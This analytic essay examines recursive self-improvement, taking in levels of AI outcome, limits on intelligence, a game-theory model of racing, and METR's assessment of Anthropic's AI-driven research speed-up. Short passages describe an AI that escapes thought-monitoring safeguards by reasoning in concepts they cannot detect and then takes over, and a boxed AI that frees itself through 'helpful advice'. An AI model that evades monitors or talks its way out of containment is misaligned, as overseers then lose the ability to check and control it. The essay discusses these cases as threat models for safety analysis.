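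Conitzer found the range of their conditions most interesting. It ran from concrete ones, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security, to abstract ones, such as deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One condition in between was that the AI must not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes, and Conitzer doesn't think this was a joke.

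He believes the conditions differed so widely because the members had different outcomes in mind. RSI might fizzle out and produce only somewhat better AI. If it really took off, he thinks the members imagined three levels of result:

- *Stronger digital systems.* The AI is a "supercharged" version of today's. It breaks into computers and proves theorems far more easily, but affects the physical world only through the kinds of connection that already exist.
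- *Systems that act in the physical world.* The AI runs factories of robots, builds new factories and perhaps launches space probes, but it still reasons in terms people can understand.
- *Systems whose concepts people can't grasp.* People see the world changing around them but can't follow what is happening. Even if the AI wanted their opinion of its decisions, they couldn't understand enough to give a useful one.

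Conitzer compares the third level to asking your dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can tell you whether it would rather eat or go to the park, but that doesn't help you choose a country, and even after the move it would barely understand what had happened.

These two levels help explain the spreadsheet. Someone who imagines the first level will ask for better computer security, including in the automated physical laboratories that people are now building. A condition about space probes would seem absurd to that person but sensible to someone who imagines the second level.

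The three levels combine two separate questions, where the AI acts and whether people can follow its reasoning, so they don't form a strict order. Conitzer mentions an AI whose concepts are beyond people but which never acts in the physical world directly. It might resemble the aliens in the 1997 film *Contact*, who send humanity plans for a device that people build without understanding the science behind it. People could also find an AI's reasoning easy to follow when it designs a bridge but impossible when it does mathematics.

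Conitzer doesn't know how anyone would argue that the second level is likely but the third is not, and he suspects that few people have thought much about it. Public warnings tend not to answer the question. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of losing control to a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Vinge had used the same number in 1993, when he imagined a willing slave with 1,000 times its owner's capabilities.

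We can't tell from either number what the machine would be like. A system that did a person's work 1,000 times as fast might belong to the first level, and so might 1,000 copies of an ordinary expert. If "smarter" refers to the quality of the machine's thought, there is no agreed scale for measuring a 1,000-fold increase. Wang's warning may be right, but it could refer to any of Conitzer's levels.

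Conitzer wants people to be able to think coherently about the possible outcomes before they go ahead, and he doesn't consider conditions such as better computer security enough. This could be possible even if the third level is beyond our understanding, because knowing that you won't understand a system is easier than understanding it. The group could in principle have learned which level to expect without being able to describe the third.

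Some safety researchers hope to avoid the problem by having AI do the research on keeping AI aligned with human interests. Conitzer thinks some help from AI is a good idea, but he sees a contradiction in automating the work completely. The AI that people build to take over the research would be their last piece of alignment research, and they would have to get it right without a clear idea of the situations it would face.

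### Thoughts in another language

Conitzer finds hints of the third level in a story from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a passage he quotes, an AI's thoughts turn into a language "in which the content differs", as scientific language differs from that of folk theory. The AI's makers rely on safeguards that check for bad thoughts, so once the AI stops thinking in terms the safeguards can detect, it gets past them without trying.

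The AI then takes over through fairly ordinary actions that a person could have thought of. Conitzer presumes that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote them this way to keep the story accessible and convincing. They probably had no alternative, since an author can't describe a plan that no human could think of.

The comparison with science is less frightening than the one with the dog, because people can learn science. Someone who believes that heavy objects fall faster can be taught otherwise in an afternoon, and can learn much of the rest of physics over several years. If an AI's concepts were related to ours in this way, people could in principle learn them. But the safeguards in the story would fail on the day the AI began to think differently, so learning its concepts ten years later would help little.

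### Slow, but not shut out?

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. On this view, a superior intelligence could have more speed and memory than we do, but no ideas that we could never understand. The supposed third level would then be the second level moving too quickly for us to follow.

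Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, considers arguments for and against a similar idea. His version of universality is a level of ability at which a learner can improve itself without limit. He takes this from computing, where a universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, though it may take much longer.

The first arguments against universality come from experience. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. Human children learn in set phases, and adults don't improve themselves at an ever-increasing rate. Programs that learned, such as Lenat's Eurisko, always eventually stopped improving. A more theoretical argument is that any learner needs some bias towards certain kinds of answer, and a stronger bias makes it learn faster but limits what it can learn.

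On the other side, Hall notes that people can't visualize four-dimensional objects but have found ways to represent them and predict their properties, and that this becomes easier with practice. He also compares modern humans with Neanderthals, who had brains about 10 per cent larger but whose technology hardly changed for 100,000 years. He thinks that only a difference in kind could explain such a large difference in results, and that a general ability to learn without limit would be enough.

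Hall finds science the most convincing example. Each person has a limited memory and eventually dies, but the scientific community keeps going, and there is no obvious upper bound on what it can learn. It has already learned things that contradict our inborn sense of up and down, such as that planets spin through space. He concludes that people can in theory learn anything that another universal learner can, and that machines will differ from people "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

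This is a good reason to distrust the comparison with dogs. People have often worked out theories of things their senses can't show them, which dogs have never done. But a long run of successes doesn't prove that there is no limit to what people can understand, because science would look much the same either way until it came close to one. Conitzer wonders whether quantum physics is already near the edge of what people can grasp intuitively.

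He also imagines an alien with a poor intuition for ordinary mechanics. It can predict the outcome of any experiment with moving objects but never conceives of the wheel. This example is a problem for the argument from universal computers. A person with enough paper could carry out every step of an AI's program by hand and get the same answer, but might not know why the answer was good or what else it made possible.

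Hall's conclusion also goes further than his definition. Two learners could each improve without limit in different directions, one at chess and the other at music, without either able to understand the other. Universality rules this out only if it means that a learner can eventually learn everything, which is harder to establish than the lack of an obvious stopping point.

Even if Hall is right, his claim holds only for scientists as a community, not for each of them. He suspects that the average person may fall just short of universality, and accepts that Newton and Einstein probably saw things that ordinary people couldn't have seen however long they took. In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan mentioned a saying that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. Thousands of people together can understand one, and perhaps millions together could understand what an AI was doing. But a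 minister who had to approve the AI's plans would still have to rely on other people's word.

Time is the most serious limitation. Hall calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware at the same price would run it 1,000 times as fast. It could then read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a person's lifetime output in a couple of weeks. A person would need 19 years to work through one week of its thinking. Universality would make the third level impossible in the long run, but someone who had to make a decision within a month might not be able to tell this AI from one at the third level.

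Hall wasn't alarmed. He thought unlimited self-improvement would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and he expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But AI became useful for programming well before it could do everything a secretary does, which weakens this part of his reassurance.

### A society that still has to wait

Favaro and Clark give a different reason to expect that people will be able to cope. In a passage Conitzer quotes from their June 2026 essay for Anthropic, they write that recursive improvement alone doesn't suggest an immediate change in industry, social organization or markets. More intelligence doesn't make it possible to find out what a drug does over decades of use, hold an election before the constitution allows it, or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. Most people would therefore experience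 the future at the pace these bottlenecks allow, even if the laboratory ran "at the speed of compute".

The idea also came up in the 1998 debate. Finney worried about "social shear", with some people pushing ahead as fast as they could while others held back. Hanson replied that the economy had worked this way for a long time, because there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice.

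The three examples hold for different reasons. Nobody can observe thirty years of a drug's effects in less than thirty years, although a better theory of the body might predict most of them. The date of an election depends on a rule, which people can change or ignore. Friendship takes time because of human nature, but plenty of people trust a machine with their private affairs much sooner than a friendship would take to form. So the first limit is fairly firm, while the other two last only as long as people keep to them.

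Favaro and Clark are probably right about a world in which AI has to work through hospitals, courts and customers. Conitzer says they don't seem to be describing his third level, and perhaps not even the second. An AI that ran its own factories would need to wait for others much less. Favaro and Clark also encourage work on ways to slow or pause the technology, so they evidently don't rely on the bottlenecks alone.

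Slowness also doesn't make something understandable. If an AI designed an economic policy that no economist could understand, and a parliament took two years to adopt it, economists might still not understand it by then. Having more time to study the policy would help only if they were capable of understanding it.

### Where improvement might stop

People often picture the result of an explosion as a perfect mind. Ord points out that discussions of RSI sometimes assume, without saying so, that improvement would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself. Their authors can then treat the result as perfectly rational or all-knowing. His list of possible ceilings starts with those limits and goes on to several that may be lower:

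- *Intelligence itself.* Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game in which the other side had a large enough advantage, and it couldn't predict everything about chaotic systems or other agents.
- *Resources.* The solar system has one star, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy. If a mind the size of a galaxy would be more intelligent than one that used a single star, it would take a very long time to build.
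- *Hardware.* The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- *Algorithms.* The best possible neural network may be far below the most intelligent system that could run on the same computing power.
- *Training data.* Available data contain little about some subjects, especially what people can't put into words, so a very intelligent system might be unable to learn certain skills.
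- *The starting point.* Limitations in the first AI could stop the climb before it reached any of the other ceilings.

The list shows that "intelligence explosion" can refer to different results. For example, two explosions could look the same for years but end at different levels of intelligence if one began with a better kind of algorithm.

Ord's equation for growth with a ceiling shows why it would be hard to see the ceiling coming. If a quantity A approaches a ceiling K, its percentage growth rate at any moment is its original rate multiplied by (1 − A/K). Suppose A has grown from 1 to 10. Its growth has slowed by 1 per cent if the ceiling is 1,000, and by 0.001 per cent if the ceiling is a million. Nobody could measure AI progress well enough to tell the two cases apart, though one explosion would end 1,000 times higher than the other.

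Limits on intelligence are a good reason to reject predictions that assume an all-knowing machine. They are a much weaker reason to think that people would understand the resulting system, because nobody knows where those limits lie relative to human understanding. A system could fall far short of perfection and still be as far above us in intelligence as we are above dogs. The limits of silicon chips and neural networks might also be temporary, since an AI that reached one could look for another kind of hardware or algorithm.

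### What people can say anyway

Physical limits apply whether or not anyone understands the machine. The nearest star other than the Sun is more than four light-years away, so no AI could use its energy within the next four years, whatever else it had discovered. Ord adds that growth beyond the solar system would be slow, with the volume within reach growing as the cube of time. If stars were evenly spread and the AI expanded at a constant speed, its resources would be growing at 3 per cent a year after a century and 0.3 per cent after a millennium. These limits are reliable if present physics is right, but they are too loose to rule out much of what people worry about.

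Conditional statements can be more useful. If an AI depends on chips that people make, those people can stop supplying it, whatever the AI is thinking. Vinge reasoned the same way about keeping an AI locked up. A prisoner who thinks a million times as fast as the guards could probably, over several years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set the prisoner free. The argument depends only on a difference in speed, so it applies even to a mind whose every thought people could understand.

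These statements are reliable only while their conditions hold. An AI that depends on human chip factories today may find another way to get computing power, and if it has concepts that people lack, they can't list all its options in advance. Conitzer's alien would have the same trouble if asked to name every way of moving a heavy stone.

Some preparations don't require a description of the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no one group gains too much power. They also think that agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives, and reforms of slow institutions, are feasible only if people work on them before an explosion starts. These steps would be sensible at the first of Conitzer's levels and probably at the second, but nobody can say whether they would matter at the third.

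People can also judge how the process would affect them, even if they can't evaluate everything it would produce. Vinge doubted that good and evil would apply to minds that merge and divide, but he named the physical extinction of the human race as a possible outcome and called it bad.

### Is the explosion the right thing to argue about?

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Noah Smith accepts that a sudden leap to "godlike levels" would be a very big deal, but he does not accept that people should spend their time arguing about whether it will happen.

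Smith's first reason is that they could do little about it. If good enough AI can set off an explosion, slower progress only postpones it. Halving the speed of progress might move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks people could organize a slowdown if they were frightened enough, but not a complete halt. He also expects an explosion to immediately outpace human alignment research, so the AI would decide on its own alignment.

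His second reason is that an explosion may not be more dangerous than current progress, or even distinguishable from it. In about three years, AI went from being unable to add numbers reliably to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, and nobody counts that as an explosion. He expects steady progress at the current pace to make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

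Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI would produce smooth economic growth. Technologies such as electric power tend to spread rapidly once they become useful enough to adopt, producing a burst of growth that then ends. Each invention creates "a whole bunch of little local Singularities", whether or not the technology itself improved suddenly.

The second reason is the stronger one. If steady progress and an explosion lead to the same machine a few years apart, what that machine is like deserves at least as much attention as how quickly it arrives. But Smith's word "godlike" describes the machine no better than "1,000 times smarter" does, and it could apply to either Conitzer's second level or his third.

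The first reason is weaker. Smith jokes that people could use the extra years to see their loved ones and try new restaurants. They could also use them to make the agreements that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, which have to come first. To support his view that a halt is impossible, Smith cites Vinge's argument that competition is too strong, since any country that banned AI would only ensure that another got it first.

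Whether this is true depends on how bad the result would be. Conitzer models the choice as a game between two players, such as companies or countries, who each decide whether to start RSI. A player who starts it gains 1, and each process does expected damage r to both players. Each player ends up with 1 − 2r if both start and 0 if neither does.

| Damage r | What each player prefers to do | Result |
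|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Start, whatever the other does | Both are better off than if neither had started |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Start, whatever the other does | Both are worse off than if neither had started |
| Above 1 | Not start, whatever the other does | Neither starts |

Vinge's argument fits the middle row, which is a prisoner's dilemma. In the bottom row, competition gives neither player a reason to start RSI, because doing so would leave that player worse off even if the other held back.

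The answer changes again if a second process adds no further risk, for instance because such processes either always end humanity or never do. When r is above 1, each player should then hold back if the other does, but start if the other starts, since holding back would no longer reduce the risk. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle alone, but each may as well light one if the other does. He thinks people could end up lighting them out of habit, after years of lighting candles too small to do any harm, and that they ought to be able to agree to stop.

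Conitzer chose his values of r only to show how the game changes, and says most people at the event would have set r much higher than 3/2. A person who expects stronger digital systems can begin to estimate r from the damage hackers do now. It is much less clear how anyone would estimate the value of an outcome they don't expect to understand.

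## A worked case: Anthropic's AI research in 2025 and 2026

The six questions also apply to real companies, and the best evidence so far comes from Anthropic. METR staff studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they write that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

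METR had reasons to expect a smaller speed-up, since research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. A marked acceleration would therefore probably require an unusually large increase in other inputs. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the METR team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Most of the METR staff on the project now accept the twofold estimate, but they still disagree about the evidence.

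### What METR could see and publish

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and figures for its spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics, excluding the most sensitive ones. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also turned down a small number of METR's requests.

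Readers can check much less than METR could. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It warns that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even the full report might not have resolved the question, because researchers at both organizations were unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together.

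Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. This reason is plausible, but with the redactions in place, outsiders cannot test the most important part of the explanation.

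Salvaggio describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic. The company did invite METR, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its work. AI companies do give METR access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic had conflicting interests. It was about to sell shares to the public and could gain from appearing to make fast progress, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for the industry to slow down.

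### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

METR's rate comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). When each model's score is plotted against its date, the slope after October 2025 is 1.9 times the slope before it.

Anthropic had done a similar calculation in the spring, and it shows how much the result can depend on where the trend is assumed to change. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. Both calculations used the same scores, but very few models came after the later break, and one of them was the unusually capable Claude Mythos Preview.

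METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card (technical report) for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR had more models to work with, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. These included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Zvi adds that without those three, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

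| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring 2026, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic, spring 2026, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR, with unreleased models | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |

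The drop to 1.4 may be related to Anthropic's earlier growth rate. METR warns that the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later progress look like a larger acceleration. If the earlier rate was 15.5 points a year, growing 1.9 times as fast would mean about 29 points a year. If a more typical earlier rate is 21 points, 29 is only 1.4 times as fast.

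METR's figure could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. Anthropic has probably sped up, but the evidence is much less exact than "two years of progress in one" suggests. At 1.1, the bottom of METR's range, there would be hardly any acceleration.

### How much of it comes from AI

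METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Most of the reasoning is missing from the public version, but Rodriguez outlines it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic was using more computing power, but METR is confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. A hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think any of these could explain why it lasted. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

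An argument by elimination can fail if it overlooks an alternative. For example, one breakthrough might not sustain a year of faster progress, but a series of them could. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, so the bend in the trend that October doesn't mark when AI began to drive it. According to Forecasting AI Futures, Anthropic had said in April that the jump to Mythos Preview came from human research. Both accounts could be right if AI's contribution grew a great deal over the next six months.

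The 80 per cent figure is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's speed of progress, not its share of the research. If that speed had risen from 100 to 200, AI would account for 80 of the extra 100, and without it the company would be moving at 120. AI would then be making research about 1.7 times as fast and contributing 40 per cent of current progress. The rest would come from people, chips and other inputs.

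### What Anthropic's own figures add

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged (accepted into its software) in May 2026. Contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this implies for a researcher's total output and found that it more than doubled under every model he tried.

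Eight times as much code can mean roughly three times as much research output. If output is the geometric mean of coding and everything else a researcher does, eight times as much code with no change in the rest gives 2.8 times the output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, coding has increased fourfold and output has doubled. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

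In September Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Zvi quotes Todd, who extrapolates from the company's data that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and that this research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

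Two data points can support very different forecasts. If the share went from 1 to 26 per cent and keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will be 51 per cent in February 2027 and reach 100 a year later. If it follows an S-shaped curve, with the odds growing by the same factor as before, it will be 92 per cent in February 2027. The last few per cent might contain the hardest work, in which case neither curve would forecast the share well.

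In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers, and because one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same training run. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the gain of 1.4 to 2 times was in the value of people's work, while the median reported gain in speed was threefold. Someone who uses AI to make ten unnecessary charts, for example, works faster without becoming much more useful.

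Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned the fourfold gain that staff reported in the spring. Taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would lose nothing by giving up AI if its technical employees instead worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. It also quoted Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift the company had observed.

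By that estimate, doubling progress would take ten times a fourfold gain, or 40-fold, so even October's 12-fold gain should have fallen well short. If METR is right, then either the estimate was too pessimistic, AI helps in ways that the polls don't measure, or more of the acceleration has other causes.

### The company's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The speed-up has to last, because a few fast weeks wouldn't add an extra year of progress. Rodriguez writes that by the time AI reaches this threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

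METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about this kind of risk twice. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the report had established it. METR said that the staff survey had too few participants and answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence.

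METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. The company had assumed that the danger begins once AI can do all of the research, as in many older accounts of self-improvement.

Anthropic still believed in August that its models were below its early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL reports that METR also concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

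By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what the company wrote next. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it stated in an amended prospectus that the company had met the threshold. It based this on how fast it was progressing overall and on the models it expected to build, and not on what its existing models had been seen to do.

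Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the future of the company's research. But "met" in the prospectus is partly a forecast, and a reader who saw only that word would probably think it described something already observed.

METR's central figures don't settle the matter either. If overall speed has doubled but AI supplied only 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has not quite doubled it, but the shortfall is far smaller than the margin of error. Cotra, writing about her METR colleagues' report, thinks it looks as though Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

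### What is improving, and by what measure?

METR's assessment describes improvement in a laboratory and its line of models. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although there are signs that these will soon matter more. This speed-up is enough for RSI in the wide sense. It also fits Clark's prosaic version if it is compounding, and METR's view that AI's contribution has grown over time supports that. Anthropic doesn't meet the stricter definitions.

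The evidence isn't enough to place the company on Cotra's scale, which depends on how fast research would go without people. In the example above, the laboratory would move at 120 without AI's extra contribution. To reach parity, AI would have to move at more than about 120 without the researchers, and METR's public findings don't include an estimate of that speed. Cotra could therefore doubt in April that AI research had reached even adequacy, and conclude in November that AI had roughly doubled the pace of research, without changing her mind about how well AI would do alone.

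The measure is narrower than "AI progress". Salvaggio notes that the benchmarks behind such indices have answers a computer can check, and that laboratories train models on this kind of problem. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. Salvaggio thinks this training explains much of the recent improvement in programming and mathematics, and that the improvement doesn't show that models are getting better in the other ways they would need to drive their own development.

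METR accepts much of this. It limits its main estimate to well-specified tasks and is less certain about broader ones. Its later finding that models design poor evaluations suggests the gap is real. But much of AI research is programming and running experiments, so faster progress on checkable tasks can still speed up the laboratory's work.

"Twice as fast" also depends on the disputed assumption that every point on the index represents the same amount of improvement. If each recent point represented half as much improvement as each earlier one, a doubled slope would mean no acceleration.

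### Does the loop sustain itself?

The speed-up METR measured could come from a loop that is too weak to keep accelerating. Two hypothetical laboratories could both double their speed between October 2025 and October 2026, with identical records up to then. In one, coding agents save everyone a fixed amount of time, so its speed stays at twice the October 2025 level. In the other, each new model speeds up research further, and its speed reaches four times that level by October 2027. METR's observation that some growth rates have recently risen again is only weak evidence for the second case.

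Outside inputs, including training compute, were also still growing. METR could rule out compute as the cause of the acceleration because it was growing no faster than before. Nobody has observed whether Anthropic would keep speeding up with a fixed supply of chips and staff, and no company in its position would choose to test this.

We can use the Slack polls to roughly check the earlier calculation, in which each ECI point would have to add about 15 per cent to research effort. Reported uplift doubled from about 6 to 12 in the roughly four months between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about 10 points in that time, so uplift would have risen by roughly 7 per cent per point. That is about half the required increase, even though the staff's figures probably exaggerate the gain. But some estimates of the requirement are as low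 as 7 per cent, so this is only weak evidence that the loop is too weak.

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the details. Even if METR is right, this only means that progress can continue. A laboratory could work at double speed for years without reaching triple speed. METR also sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration. That warning is sensible, but the public evidence can't show whether the loop sustains itself.

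### What form does the growth have?

The public evidence can't settle this question either. The AECI data fit one steady slope followed by a steeper one, but they might also fit a curve that has been bending upwards throughout. The data also can't show whether growth is super-exponential, which depends on the scale, or whether it is heading for infinity.

By Ord's argument, the most useful thing to know would be how quickly the cycles of self-improvement are getting shorter. The three unreleased models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. These dates appear to be a month or two apart, but the gaps between them don't measure the length of a cycle, and the published findings don't show when each model began to help develop the next.

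### Where does it fall on the takeoff scales?

Only scales based on research progress show much change. Zvi thinks a twofold speed-up puts Anthropic several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. But the company could be ahead of the scenario's speed and still behind its milestones, which describe AI that can replace the best engineers and researchers. Anthropic's employees were still mostly using AI as an assistant.

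A twofold speedup is also well short of what most people mean by an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden asked whether more than three years of progress would happen in one year, a pace that only the top of METR's range would reach. In the September warning, scientists imagined a year's progress happening in weeks.

The case cannot yet be classified on any economic scale, though revenue at the leading AI companies has been growing faster each year. Todd calculates that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He attributes much of this acceleration to Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold.

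The growth rate of a total can rise in this way even if each part grows at a constant rate. Suppose one company has revenue of 90 that triples every year, and another has revenue of 10 that grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. The rate rises only because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of the total each year.

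### What would it produce?

A doubled rate of improvement means that whatever Anthropic is building will arrive sooner, but we can infer very little from the rate about what it will be. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Salvaggio cites, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. To reach that forecast from METR's findings, he has to assume that progress on checkable tasks will carry over to all other tasks.

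Speed does affect how much people can check. Rodriguez worries that each round leaves less time to verify that a new model is safe before it helps build the next. If thorough testing takes three months and a successor used to arrive after six, testers had time to spare. If development becomes twice as fast, testing ends just as the successor arrives, and if it speeds up any further, the successor arrives before testing is finished.

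People who agree about the speed can still disagree about the outcome. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei describing the size of the risks as "something we could change with our actions". Zvi thinks that if full RSI came within a year, it would probably kill everyone. METR's measurements can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether people could control the resulting systems.

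### The same speed-up under different names

Zvi writes that "a naive extrapolation" puts full RSI less than a year away. Rodriguez thinks Anthropic "might be on the cusp" of RSI. Salvaggio, reading the same report, thinks the models have become better at checkable tasks but sees no reason to expect a loop that amplifies itself. METR says AI assistance has probably doubled Anthropic's pace.

Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions of RSI. Anthropic has not started RSI by the strict, fully autonomous definition that the Indian Express uses, but it started some time ago by the wide definition. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) describes RSI as AI building itself and "leading to a rapid explosion in capabilities", which makes the explosion part of the definition and drops Bostrom's distinction between RSI and an intelligence explosion.

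The argument over whether Anthropic has met its threshold is also partly about wording, since it depends on whether expected models count. Agreeing on terms wouldn't resolve the other disputes. Zvi and Salvaggio could both accept the figure of 1.9 and still disagree about whether models will learn to choose research problems, notice that an approach has failed and start again. If models begin to do this reliably, Salvaggio's main objection will be much weaker. Zvi's extrapolation will have failed if models get much better at programming over the next year but still can't do these things.

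Whether AI really caused 80 per cent of the acceleration and whether bottlenecks will appear are also questions of fact. Zvi's "no clear bottlenecks in the way" is close to METR's finding but omits METR's warning that it may have missed some. He concedes that the estimates could be wrong, that progress could meet bottlenecks and that the laboratories could choose to stop. METR's doubts better reflect the strength of the evidence, but they are no reason to delay precautions. Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at the think tank RAND, told Marketplace in late November that now is the time to prepare, advice that holds whichever reading is correct.

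The redacted part of METR's report contains some of the evidence that would help with the factual disputes. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks. Zvi would have Congress subpoena the company so that legislators could read the full report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.
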